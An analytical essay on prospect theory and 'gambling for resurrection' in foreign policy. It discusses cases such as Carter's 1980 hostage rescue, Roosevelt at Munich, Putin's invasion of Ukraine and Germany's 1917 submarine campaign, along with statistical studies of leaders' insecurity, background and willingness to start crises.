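On 4 November 1979, Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans hostage. They still held 53 on 24 April 1980, when Carter sent a military team to free them. The team needed six working helicopters but had only five at its first landing site in the desert, so it abandoned the rescue. A helicopter then hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

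McDermott places Carter in the domain of losses. Carter had led Ronald Reagan by two to one in December but had fallen behind him by the spring. In late March, 60 percent of Americans thought Carter was too soft on Iran. Talks through Iran's president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, collapsed on 1 April. McDermott argues that Carter never accepted the hostages' captivity as the status quo and still measured his options against the situation before the crisis.

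Some of her other evidence is weaker. She notes that Carter's success rate in Senate votes fell from 81.4 percent in 1979 to 73.3 percent in 1980. But a president who wins nearly three-quarters of his votes is not obviously losing, and the 1980 figure presumably includes votes after the raid.

The administration considered five options. Officials agreed on how risky each was, and the table lists the options from least to most risky in their view.

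| Option | Best outcome, in McDermott's account | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Iran releases the hostages once its politics settle | The captivity drags on and Carter looks weak |
| Impose sanctions | Pressure eventually frees the hostages | Iran harms the hostages in retaliation |
| Attempt a rescue | The hostages come home at once and US prestige recovers | Hostages die, the region turns against the US and Carter loses the election |
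| Mine Iran's harbors | Pressure eventually frees the hostages | The conflict escalates and draws in the Soviet Union |
| Attack Iran | The US punishes Iran but does not free the hostages directly | As with mining, but more likely |

Officials considered the rescue a medium risk, but by McDermott's measure it was the riskiest option because it had the best possible outcome and one of the worst. Her ranking holds only if war could have ended no worse than a failed rescue, which is doubtful because officials rejected war for fear of its consequences. If war could have ended worse, her rule cannot rank the two. But the rescue still had a wider range of possible outcomes than waiting or sanctions, and Carter was mainly choosing among those three.

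Estimates of the raid's chances varied widely. Charles Beckwith, who later led it, told the military chiefs at the start of planning that the probability of success was zero. A CIA (1979) memorandum from 15 November gave any rescue within two weeks "a very low probability of success". Later planning may have improved the odds. In an undated paper, the Joint Task Force that prepared the raid rated the team's mechanical ability to complete it at 60 to 70 percent and Iran's ability to frustrate it at 15 to 30 percent. If these were independent probabilities, the chance of success was between 42 and 60 percent. The press later reported a CIA estimate that 60 percent of the hostages would die, but the agency's deputy director denied that the CIA had prepared such a document.

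Carter was confident, and even after the raid failed he wrote in his diary that the team had "every possibility of success". An official review, summarized in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the raid, found the plan feasible but high-risk.

McDermott argues that sanctions and negotiation had a higher expected value than the rescue, and points out that negotiation did free the hostages in January 1981. But Carter could not have known in April 1980 that it would. In the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared by the Iran Task Force*, analysts predicted that the militants would refuse an order from Bani-Sadr to release the hostages. They thought some might even defy Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, though the chance was probably less than 50 percent.

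The two theories are hard to tell apart, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a successful rescue is worth 100, a failed one is worth 0, and the odds are even. A risk-neutral president launches the raid if waiting is worth less than 50. Under prospect theory with its 1992 parameters, a president who still judges outcomes against the situation before the crisis launches it if waiting is worth less than 59. A president who has accepted the captivity as the new baseline launches it only if waiting is worth less than 27.

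The reference point could therefore easily have determined whether the raid went ahead. But to show that Carter was not simply maximizing expected value, a historian would have to show that he valued waiting at between 50 and 59. Nobody can measure a president's values that precisely, and if O'Neill is right about scales, such a value may not exist.

Carter's advisers provide better evidence. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought mainly about the hostages' lives, and none had died. In McDermott's account, he had come to terms with the situation and wanted to wait. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted a rescue because he thought about American prestige, which had already suffered. Carter was usually closer to Vance but this time sided with Brzezinski. McDermott attributes this to their shared sense of loss.

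However, Vance also disagreed with Brzezinski about the facts. He believed that Iran would free the hostages once they were no longer politically useful, that a raid would kill some of them, and that Iran could retaliate by seizing other Americans. Anyone who believed this would have opposed the raid, whatever his reference point. Carter also faced an election in November, and a successful rescue might have saved his presidency. McDermott acknowledges that psychology may add little to an explanation when political self-interest favors the same choice.

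### Roosevelt in the Munich crisis

In September 1938, Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German population. President Franklin Roosevelt avoided any public role at first. On 26 September he appealed to the governments involved to keep negotiating. The next day he suggested a conference to Hitler but added that the United States would take on no obligations. On 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Germany could have the territory.

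In *Roosevelt and the Munich Crisis*, Farnham (1992) argues that Roosevelt's preferences reversed because he came to frame the decision differently, and that he then accepted risk to avoid a loss. She also finds that he gave extra weight to outcomes that seemed certain (the certainty effect).

To establish Roosevelt's reference point, a historian would need evidence from before the appeal that he had begun to see a European war as a loss for the United States and not just as Europe's problem.

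It is also unclear which option was the gamble. Making an appeal was politically risky for Roosevelt, because many voters wanted to stay out of Europe's quarrels. A week earlier, he had told the British ambassador that he might face impeachment if their secret conversation became known. But if the main danger was war, silence may have been the bigger gamble, because an appeal might have made war less likely.

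Expected utility theory can also explain Roosevelt's reversal, because the facts had changed. Between 22 and 24 September, Hitler rejected the terms brought by the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and demanded more. A president with fixed preferences might stay quiet while war was only possible and act once it seemed days away. In the disease experiment, people reversed their choice when only the wording changed. Roosevelt's reversal would be comparable only if his view of the likely outcomes had stayed the same.

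Farnham's 1997 book, also titled *Roosevelt and the Munich Crisis*, attributes Roosevelt's wider policy to a conflict of values. The danger in Europe called for more American involvement, but domestic politics required him to keep the country out of any war. After Munich, he turned to helping Britain and France rearm. This explanation does not require him to have treated gains and losses differently.

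### Eisenhower, the Shah and the problem of chosen cases

McDermott's other cases also fit her prediction, but each has a plausible rival explanation. In 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. Eisenhower was popular and powerful, and McDermott calls his refusal to join them cautious. She thinks the British and French leaders took risks because they saw their position in the region weakening. But Eisenhower told the French ambassador that America's interest in the canal was less direct than France's or Britain's. Having less at stake would give the United States less reason to fight, whether Eisenhower saw himself as winning or losing.

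In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Eisenhower lied in public about the plane's purpose. McDermott interprets the lie as a risk Eisenhower took while facing losses. But American officials assumed the pilot was dead, so the lie probably looked safer than it was.

Her fourth case is the exiled Shah of Iran. Carter refused to let him into the United States in January 1979, when the president's position was fairly good, and admitted him for medical treatment in October, when it was worse. After the embassy seizure, Carter pressed him to leave. McDermott counts the January refusal as cautious but both admitting him and pressing him to leave as risky. She could be right each time, since circumstances had changed, but the analyst has a lot of freedom if opposite actions can both count as gambles. Carter had also learned by October that the Shah was seriously ill.

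McDermott chose decisions that other theories seemed unable to explain, and she describes her method as a demonstration of prospect theory, not a test of it against other theories. Her four cases can show that the theory is usable, but not how often leaders facing losses take risks.

The same problem affects the broader literature. A 1994 volume edited by Farnham covers the Roosevelt and hostage cases, as well as Soviet policy towards Syria in 1966 and 1967. Its publisher says that the three cases "generally support" the theory and that the contributors discuss rival explanations. But we would also need to know about leaders who faced losses and did nothing dramatic, and few books cover them.

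A statistical study could include those leaders. Huth, Bennett and Gelpi's study of great-power rivals comes closest, but it was mainly about uncertainty, so it gives little idea of how much more often leaders gamble when they are losing.

### Interventions far from home

Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, applies the theory to great powers' interventions in regions that pose no direct threat to their homelands. He argues that leaders start these interventions because they fear losing relative power, status or prestige. They often continue as the costs rise, and may even take risks against other great powers to rescue a failing intervention.

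Prospect theory can explain this persistence if leaders do not adjust to their losses. Each setback then leaves them further below their reference point, and withdrawal means accepting the whole loss for certain. Under expected utility theory, money and lives already lost should not affect the decision, unless withdrawal would damage a government's reputation or its leaders' careers.

*Balancing risks* (Taliaferro 2004) examines Germany in the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the United States in the Korean War, and Japan's wars with China and the United States. Some American decisions in Korea fit poorly with the theory that leaders gamble to avoid losses. American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950 after a major victory, when President Harry Truman seemed to be winning. After China intervened and drove them back, Truman refused to extend the war to China and dismissed General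 Douglas MacArthur, who had wanted to extend it.

A supporter of the theory could reply that Truman had started to see a united Korea as the goal, so stopping at the border would have felt like a loss. His later caution could reflect the weight people give to a small chance of a much larger loss, here a war with the Soviet Union. Both replies are reasonable, but together they let the theory explain boldness after a victory and restraint after a defeat, the opposite of its usual prediction.

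### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Scholars quickly applied the theory to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Soodavar (2022) did so the next day in *The psychology behind the Kremlin's war in Ukraine*. In *Risk, Reward, and Ruin*, an essay for SIWPS, a Columbia University institute for the study of war and peace, Costanzo asks why Vladimir Putin, who had a reputation as a pragmatic risk-taker who kept his losses small in Georgia, Crimea and Syria, began a much larger and more dangerous war. Costanzo argues that loss aversion explains the invasion better than rational strategy does, and traces Putin's discontent to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

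But that collapse happened in 1991. If it was Putin's reference point throughout, including in his more cautious years, it cannot by itself explain why he changed.

Marandici (2022), in *Loss Aversion, Neo-imperial Frames and Territorial Expansion*, gives a better account of timing, though his case is the 2014 annexation of Crimea. He follows how Putin saw his position during the protests in Kyiv and finds that it shifted back and forth between gains and losses. He attributes the annexation to Putin's greater willingness to take risks when he saw himself losing, under the influence of officials with imperial ambitions. Costanzo uses the same theory but gives the annexation as an example of Putin's restraint.

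The main rival explanation is that Putin misjudged the odds. 19FortyFive (2022) argues that he most likely thought the invasion carried little risk and promised a large reward. The forces that advanced on Kyiv were poorly prepared for a long war, which supports this view. If Putin expected a quick victory, he did not see the invasion as a gamble, and it can be explained without any special attitude to losses. He may also have had a preventive motive, since Ukraine was getting stronger with Western help.

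Putin's later decisions may be a better test. By September 2022 he knew the war had brought heavy losses, and after Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region, he called up 300,000 reservists. He acted much like a gambler trying to win back his losses, but a ruler who feared losing power if he were defeated might have done the same.

Evidence about Putin's reference point comes mostly from his public statements. The Small Wars Journal article on his decisions says these statements may contain only what the Russian state wants outsiders to hear, but argues that his real positions are probably not radically different. However, describing a conquest as the recovery of something lost makes it sound more legitimate, so Putin's talk of lost territory is weak evidence that he felt a loss.

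### Where do reference points come from?

Jack Levy's central criticism is that prospect theory does not explain how people come to have their reference points, as Tversky and Kahneman had conceded. An analyst can therefore pick one after the fact. A leader might compare his options with what his country has now, what it used to have, what he expected it to have, or what a rival has. Levy does not conclude that the theory is useless, and *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* sets out its implications before turning to such problems.

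McDermott treats the current state of affairs as the default reference point and looks for independent evidence of any other. She trusts memoirs most when they make their writer look bad. This limits an analyst's freedom to choose the reference point, especially if the evidence predates the decision, but it does not settle which kind of loss matters. Polls measure a president's popularity, whereas prospect theory concerns whether the outcomes of a particular choice lie above or below his reference point. Eisenhower was popular during the Suez crisis, but he could still have seen a divided alliance or a stronger Soviet position in the Middle East as a loss.

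Group decisions create another difficulty. McDermott focuses on crises because secrecy and lack of time give a president unusual freedom, but even then the advisers present can affect how he sees the problem. Carter approved the rescue on 11 April, while Vance was on vacation. When Vance returned, Carter heard his objections and confirmed the decision. If a group's members have different reference points, the theory cannot predict which one will prevail. An analyst needs to know who has the authority to decide and whose description of the problem that person accepts.

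### When both sides think they are losing

Levy also argues that states adjust to gains faster than to losses. Notes on his 1997 article at Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' summaries, describe the adjustment to gains, in which people begin to judge later outcomes from their new position. McDermott reports signs of the same difference in how fast people adjust to gains and losses.

If one state takes a province from another, both may therefore count it as their own long afterwards. Argentina still claimed the Falkland Islands in 1982, 149 years after Britain took control of them. Argentina's government seized the islands that April and a few weeks later refused to give them up, although Britain had sent a fleet to retake them.

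We can estimate how much this matters by putting prospect theory's 1992 parameters into Fearon's bargaining model. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning all of a territory, and war costs each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory.

| How each side sees the territory | Least it will accept | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with no reference point | 40% | 20 points |
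| Counts half of it as its own | 33% | 33 points |
| Counts all of it as its own | 48% | 5 points |

Loss aversion makes peace easier when both sides have accepted an even division, because they care more about what they could lose than about what they could gain. But if each side counts the whole territory as its own, almost any compromise feels like a large, certain loss, and war offers a chance of avoiding most of it. In that situation, if each side's losses from fighting were worth only a twentieth of the territory, no division would satisfy both.

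The calculation also partly answers the objection that prospect theory ignores the opponent. People in the experiments chose between gambles with fixed odds, but in a crisis the odds depend on what the other side does. A government that knows its rival sees a territory as lost may offer more or avoid a confrontation. A leader who would have fought to avoid a loss may then never have to, so his willingness to gamble won't appear in a list of wars. Historians who study only the gambles leaders took could therefore underestimate the influence of losses in some disputes, even if they exaggerate it in others.

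## Do leaders who fear losing office gamble on war?

Carter in 1980 and Putin in 2022 may have gambled because they felt they were losing, but each also had his own position to protect. If a leader expects to lose power unless he wins, he has a reason to fight even when the war is a bad bet for his country. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Economists use the same phrase for owners of a failing bank who make very risky loans because they will lose the bank anyway and others will bear most of any further losses.

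### How voters can keep a losing war going

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) treat a head of government as someone who works for the voters but knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. Voters can't tell whether a war was a sensible decision when the leader made it, or whether he is adventurous or timid by nature, so they have to judge him by how the war turns out.

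Voters threaten to dismiss any leader who loses a war because the threat discourages foolish wars. This sometimes leads them to dismiss a capable leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. But if they forgave every lost war that had seemed reasonable to the leader, a reckless leader could always claim that the war had seemed reasonable.

Once a war is going badly, the same threat makes the leader continue it. Suppose the country would lose 20 by settling now. If it fights on, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and gaining 100, and an 80 percent chance of being defeated and losing 60. On average, it would lose 28 by fighting on, so well-informed voters would want to settle. But if they dismiss any leader who does not win, settling ends his career for certain, while fighting on gives him a 20 percent chance of saving it. Voters cannot punish him more for a heavy defeat than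 for a settlement, because he loses office either way.

Before the war, the threat would have made this leader cautious. If he had an 80 percent chance of staying in office in peacetime, he would not have started a war that he had a 20 percent chance of winning. But a leader who was sure to lose the next election might have started it, because he would have lost office anyway. The argument can explain long wars, and it can also explain new ones when the leader is in serious trouble before the fighting begins.

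Voters might do better if they were kinder to leaders who back down. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a model in which the best policy depends on the total cost of a war. If the cost is low, voters should reward backing down more than going to war. The leader then takes full account of the costs of fighting, although she still sometimes fights. If the cost is high, voters should punish her for backing down, because this strengthens her bargaining position and, in the model, always results in peace. In practice, knowing which policy voters should follow requires a correct estimate of the war's cost, and voters usually know less about that than their government does.

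### Taking risks when nothing is secret

A leader can want to gamble even if everyone has the same information, as Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show. Their leader cares only about staying in office. To do so, he needs the support of at least half of the selectorate, the group of people who have a say in who rules. In a democracy these are the voters, and elsewhere they may be generals or party officials. Each of the n members supports him with probability s, which rises with the outcome of the dispute. His chance of keeping office is roughly

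Φ[√n(s − ½)]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose the selectorate has 200 members and s equals the outcome, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the outcome is certain to be 0.45, the number in brackets is −0.71 and the leader has about a 24 percent chance of keeping office. He could instead take an even gamble between 0.30 and 0.60, which also averages 0.45. He has almost no chance of surviving at 0.30 but a 92 percent chance at 0.60, so the gamble nearly doubles his overall chance, to about 46 percent.

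| Average outcome | Chance of keeping office if the outcome is certain | Chance with an even gamble of 0.15 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 76% | 54% |

(The formula makes the number of supporters about twice as variable as it should be. An exact calculation gives 9 percent for a certain 0.45 and 50 percent for the gamble, so the reason to gamble is even stronger.)

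The same leader is risk-acceptant over bad outcomes and risk-averse over good ones, because his chance of survival rises slowly while most people oppose him, steeply as support approaches one half, and slowly again once he has a comfortable majority. Prospect theory gives a similar S-shaped curve but explains it by psychology. Here the curve results from a rule that removes the leader when he lacks a majority, however he feels about losses. Goemans and Fey point out that Fearon's claim that risk-acceptant leaders are rare does not cover leaders like this one.

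If the leader facing 0.45 could choose any gamble with the same average, he would choose one with a 73 percent chance of 0.61 and a 27 percent chance of total defeat. This gamble would keep him in office 69 percent of the time. Since he would probably lose office after a mild defeat anyway, he accepts a small chance of disaster in exchange for a slightly better result the rest of the time. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that real leaders can rarely design a gamble so precisely, and suggest that a leader might hesitate if total defeat brought a much worse fate than losing office.

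The formula implies that leaders with larger selectorates have more extreme attitudes to risk. The gamble between 0.30 and 0.60 raises a leader's chance of keeping office from 41 to 43 percent if he has 20 people to satisfy, and from 1 to 50 percent if he has 2,000. But the formula assumes that people make up their minds independently. If one news report can sway a thousand of them at once, a large electorate is less predictable than the formula implies, and the leader has less to gain by gambling.

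### Why the winning side may not buy peace

A government that is winning could offer its opponent enough to make the gamble unattractive. Whether it will depends on what each leader needs to stay in office. Suppose the war, on its current course, will give the winning side 80 percent of a territory. Each selectorate has 200 members, and the winning leader has an even chance of staying in office if he ends up with half the territory. The table compares two losing leaders who need different amounts.

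| Share that gives the losing leader an even chance of survival | His best gamble | Smallest settlement he will accept | Winning leader's chance of survival if he concedes it | Winning leader's chance if he lets his rival gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 24% chance of 82% of the territory, otherwise nothing | 60% | 8% | 76% |
| 40% | 41% chance of 49% of the territory, otherwise nothing | 38% | 95% | 82% |

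The losing leader who needs two-thirds of the territory will not settle for less than 60 percent. The winning leader lets the war continue because conceding that much would almost certainly end his career. A losing leader who needs only 40 percent will accept a settlement that both leaders can survive politically.

In this model, war can continue even when both sides agree about how it is going and neither doubts the other's promises. The problem is that each leader's own supporters can't make a credible promise to him. They would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a bad position, because he could then make peace. But once the bad outcome arrives, they have no reason to keep him. The model leaves out the costs of war, but the losing leader strictly prefers to gamble, so he would still do so if those costs were small.

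### Germany's submarines

Goemans and Fey's test case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, including ships from neutral countries. By then, Germany's leaders had become pessimistic about the war. On 18 December 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides to state their terms for peace. The next day, Britain's new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparations and guarantees that included the removal of Prussia's military caste. On 9 January, the Kaiser and his advisers approved the submarine campaign, which began on 1 February.

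Germany's leaders knew that unrestricted submarine warfare would probably bring the United States into the war. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who commanded the army, wrote the day before the decision that he and his colleagues expected this. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign and called it a throw of the dice with Germany's existence as the stake. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked him where he expected Germany to be by the autumn without the submarines.

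In Goemans and Fey's account, Germany's rulers needed a profitable peace because they had asked the working class for enormous sacrifices but refused to share power in return. They planned to reward soldiers with conquered land and make the enemy pay for the war so that they would not have to raise taxes. A peace without gains might have brought a revolution. British leaders also had to reward their people, but they could do it by extending the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. Germany's rulers were therefore in the position of the losing leader who needs two-thirds of the territory, and the British had little reason to offer them the gains they needed. The British cabinet heard on 28 December that a submarine campaign was likely, and still did not soften its terms.

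There is good evidence against two of the rival explanations. Germany was probably not trying to signal its determination, because it had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and stopped both when neutral countries protested. It also doesn't seem to have been driven mainly by fear that its enemies would break a settlement, because it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, and restoring it would have made Germany harder to defend in a later war.

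It is harder to show that the leaders gambled for their own sake and not for Germany's. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made very good and very bad outcomes more likely without improving Germany's average prospects. In August 1916, the interior secretary, Karl Helfferich, had predicted a catastrophe. But the navy claimed that it could force Britain to negotiate before American help arrived. Hindenburg's deputy, Erich Ludendorff, doubted that the submarines would defeat Britain outright, but hoped a shortage of ships would make it accept sensible terms. Anyone who believed this could have chosen the campaign out of patriotism. The British terms would have been hard on the country as well as its rulers, so a chancellor with no fear for his job might have made the same decision.

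Bethmann did have reason to fear for his job. A member of the German parliament wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor's days were numbered unless he gave in. However, the threat came from the generals, and he was in danger for refusing the gamble, not for failing to deliver a profitable peace. The model cannot account for this because it treats the government as one leader.

The United States declared war in April 1917. In November 1918, the Kaiser lost his throne and fled to the Netherlands. The Germans elected Hindenburg president seven years later.

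### What happens to leaders who lose

Losing office is worse for some leaders than for others. Goemans (2000) distinguishes three fates after a lost war: staying in power, losing power, and losing power and also being exiled, imprisoned or killed. He finds that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to suffer the third fate after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. Mixed regimes contain several competing groups but exclude a large part of the population from power. One example is Imperial Germany, where voters elected a parliament that did not choose the government.

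Suppose a leader values staying in power at 1, a safe retirement at 0.6, and prison or death at 0. His war is going badly. If he fights on, he has a 30 percent chance of winning and staying in power and a 70 percent chance of a disaster that ends in prison, so fighting on is worth 0.3 to him. A dictator who would stay in power after a modest defeat should settle, because settling is worth 1 to him. An elected leader who could retire safely should also settle, because that is worth 0.6. A leader who would go to prison even after a modest defeat should fight on, because settling is worth 0 to him.

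Goemans develops this argument in *War and Punishment*. Democracies withdraw from a war they are not winning to appease the public, and autocracies withdraw so that their enemies at home cannot overthrow them. Leaders of mixed regimes see little additional risk in continuing. Saddam Hussein's conduct in 1991 fits the claim about autocracies. He accepted a ceasefire after losing Kuwait, crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

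A leader's likely fate can also affect whether he goes to war. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), argue that leaders concede more when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. In Fearon's bargaining model, suppose two sides have even odds of winning a territory, and fighting is as bad for each side as losing a tenth of it. A risk-neutral leader will accept 40 percent. Now suppose he loses power if he ends up with less than half, whether by war or settlement. If losing power is as bad for him as losing another tenth of the territory, he will insist on 45 percent. If it means prison and is as bad as losing three-tenths, he will insist on half. If both leaders face prison, only an even split can prevent war.

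Debs and Goemans report that their theory correctly predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime become involved in wars. They also argue that democracies rarely fight each other because their leaders can make concessions and retire safely. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had given almost the opposite explanation, that democratic leaders avoid risky wars because they are especially likely to lose office after a defeat.

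The political scientist Sarah Croco has argued that voters punish leaders for defeat mainly when those leaders were responsible for the war, so a leader who inherited a war can end it more safely. Russia's Bolsheviks had opposed the First World War, and within four months of taking power they gave up a huge amount of territory to leave it, though Russia's army had also largely collapsed by then. In civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders who were responsible for the war were more likely than other leaders to be punished if it went badly, which gave them a reason to continue. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to have extreme outcomes.

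This effect could be hard to separate from commitment to the cause. Leaders who start a war may care more about winning it than their successors do, and would then fight longer even if nobody threatened to punish them.

### Do insecure leaders start more conflicts?

A diversionary war is a conflict that a leader starts to protect his political position at home. Scholars have proposed two psychological reasons for such wars in addition to gambling for resurrection. A leader may blame a foreign enemy for his own failures, or he may expect a rally-round-the-flag effect, in which an outside threat unites the public behind him.

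Individual cases rarely show whether fear of losing office led a leader to use force. In August 1998, President Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on targets in Sudan and Afghanistan three days after he admitted to an affair with a White House intern. But al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies less than two weeks before the strikes, so a president who faced no scandal might also have ordered them.

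The statistical evidence is mixed. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), note that researchers had described almost every kind of regime as especially prone to diversionary war, but that none of these claims had found general support. Studies of the rally effect had also disagreed. Some results even suggested that leaders fight when they are more secure. One study found that democracies enter wars early in the electoral cycle, and another concluded that American presidents are more willing to use force when they are popular.

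Chiozza and Goemans tested the idea on leaders instead of countries, with data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. For each year a leader held office, they recorded whether he started an international crisis and whether he lost power. Their main finding was that leaders at higher risk of losing office start fewer crises. The table shows their estimates for a single year. The figures for starting a crisis compare leaders with a low and a high risk of losing office.

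| Regime | Starts a crisis, if secure | Starts a crisis, if insecure | Loses office at peace | Loses office after a victory | Loses office after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 0.8% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.1% | 15% | 7% | 13% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 0.9% | 17% | 9% | 15% |
| In turmoil | 5.1% | 1.8% | 17% | 9% | 15% |

Secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. The rally effect did not appear either, since leaders in circumstances that made a crisis likely were more likely to lose office. But victory roughly halved the chance of losing office, and defeat did not significantly raise it. These figures make a crisis look like quite a good gamble for an insecure leader, so it is more surprising that so few insecure leaders started one.

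The study also gives a reason why democracies are relatively peaceful. Democratic leaders were about half as likely as autocrats to start a crisis, but the difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for the greater risk of losing office in a democracy.

### Which causes which?

Conflict also affects a leader's hold on office, so simply comparing secure and insecure leaders could mislead in either direction. If starting a crisis endangers a leader, researchers will find many insecure leaders among those who started one, even if all of them were safe beforehand. If leaders start only the crises they expect to win, and winning makes them safer, leaders who have been through crises will be unusually secure. Researchers could not tell from either pattern whether fear of losing office led anyone to act.

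Chiozza and Goemans dealt with this by predicting each leader's risk of losing office and his inclination to start a crisis from other facts about him and his country. They then used these predictions in place of what actually happened. The method needs facts that affect only one side of the relationship. They assumed that a leader's age, the usual time in office in his country and the outcomes of conflicts affect his job security but do not directly affect whether he starts a crisis. They also assumed that the number of borders his country has, the time since the last crisis and whether the country is a major power affect whether he starts a crisis but do not directly affect his job security.

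Separating the two directions can reveal effects that cancel each other out. In these results, economic growth makes leaders more secure, which makes them more likely to start a crisis, but growth also makes crises less likely for other reasons. A study that only compared growth with crises would find almost no relationship.

However, some of the assumptions are doubtful. Age could affect a leader's boldness as well as his job security. The use of conflict outcomes is a bigger concern, because many crises began and ended in the same year. In such a year, a victory or a draw lowers the leader's predicted risk of losing office, so leaders who started crises may look secure partly because their crises ended well. When Chiozza and Goemans allowed for a direct effect of outcomes on starting a crisis, the estimated effect of insecurity halved, from −0.33 to −0.165, but remained statistically significant.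 Insecurity therefore probably did make leaders more cautious on average, but perhaps by much less than the table suggests.

Their test also covers only the start of a crisis. If a country was still involved in an earlier crisis, they counted that year as one in which it did not start a crisis. Downs and Rocke's central case is a leader who continues a losing war, and a study of new crises cannot show whether such leaders gamble.

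### Elections and coups

A later book by the same two scholars, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), divides insecure leaders by how they expect to lose power. Leaders who fear a coup or a revolution have much to gain and little to lose from a conflict, while the opposite is true of leaders who expect to lose an election. The book finds support for this in more than 80 years of international conflict and in the history of Central America from 1848 to 1918.

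A conflict can help a leader who fears a coup even if he doesn't win it, for example by giving him a reason to send disloyal troops to the border. He also risks exile or death if his enemies at home remove him, so losing a war may add little to his danger. A disastrous war would do more harm to a prime minister who expects to lose an election, because he can otherwise look forward to retirement and perhaps a comeback.

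This distinction could reconcile the theory with the 2003 result. Suppose that a secure leader has a 1 percent chance of starting a crisis in a given year. Among 100 insecure leaders, 90 fear losing an election and have a 0.5 percent chance, while ten fear a coup and have a 3 percent chance. The average for insecure leaders is 0.75 percent. Researchers who did not separate the two groups would conclude that insecurity makes leaders more peaceful, even though the leaders who feared a coup were three times as likely as secure leaders to start a crisis.

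Rivals' behavior may also hide the effect. If a foreign government sees that a leader badly needs a success abroad, it may avoid disputes with him or settle them quickly. He would then have fewer chances to start a crisis and would appear peaceful in the data.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is the most familiar example of a diversionary war. General Leopoldo Galtieri's military government faced a recession, and a large protest took place in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. But the junta had already decided to invade by then, and its members did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, so they may not have seen the invasion as much of a gamble.

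Galtieri's refusal to withdraw once the British fleet was on its way fits gambling for resurrection better, because giving up the islands would probably have ended his rule. He fell within days of the Argentine surrender in June, and a military court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his conduct of the war.

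## Are some leaders more willing to take risks because of who they are?

Two leaders in the same crisis, with equally insecure jobs, may choose differently because of their temperaments or experiences. Historians take this for granted, but Serwer (2016) complains in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War* that American political scientists long attributed war to institutions and international conditions and paid little attention to differences between leaders.

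To test the idea, researchers need facts about many leaders, including those who never came close to war. Goemans, Chiozza and a colleague had already compiled Archigos, a list of the world's leaders with the dates they took and left office. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis then searched encyclopedias and biographies for details of each leader's life, such as military service, education, earlier jobs, marriages and children. Their LEAD dataset (Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions) covers 1875 to 2004. About 22 percent of the leaders had been in combat, 9 percent had served in the military without seeing combat, and 26 percent had been rebels.

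### Soldiers and rebels

One old theory about soldiers who become heads of government is that military service teaches people to see force as a solution. Another, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington developed in the 1950s, is that soldiers are reluctant to fight because they know how much harm war does. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, suggested that both could be right, because service makes leaders comfortable with force but combat also teaches them its dangers. They therefore expected the most warlike former soldiers to be those who had never seen combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush.

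Researchers compared leaders year by year from 1875 to 2001, adjusting for the country's power, its type of government, the leader's age, recent disputes and several other factors.

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a militarized dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

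The version published in 2014 reports the same main finding, that leaders who were once rebels, or who served in the military but never saw combat, are the most likely to start disputes and wars.

Without the adjustments, combat veterans started disputes in 22 percent of years, almost as often as leaders who had served but not fought (24 percent) and much more often than leaders who had never served (14 percent). The difference between combat veterans and civilians disappears after the adjustments. This could be because strong countries start more disputes and their leaders have perhaps been to war more often.

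Horowitz and Stam begin their paper with the 2004 American election, in which George W. Bush, who had served in the National Guard, ran against John Kerry, a decorated Vietnam veteran. But their results by type of government give little reason to apply the finding to the United States. The table shows how many percentage points each background adds to the yearly chance that a leader with only that background starts a dispute.

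| Background | In extreme autocracies | In all other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Military service without combat | +15 | +1 |
| Military service with combat | +8 | −1 |
| Rebel | +6 | +9 |

Outside extreme autocracies, neither kind of military service has an effect distinguishable from zero. A separate analysis of 1945 to 1999 found that service without combat added 7.5 points in countries without military rule, but these included civilian dictatorships, which could account for the result.

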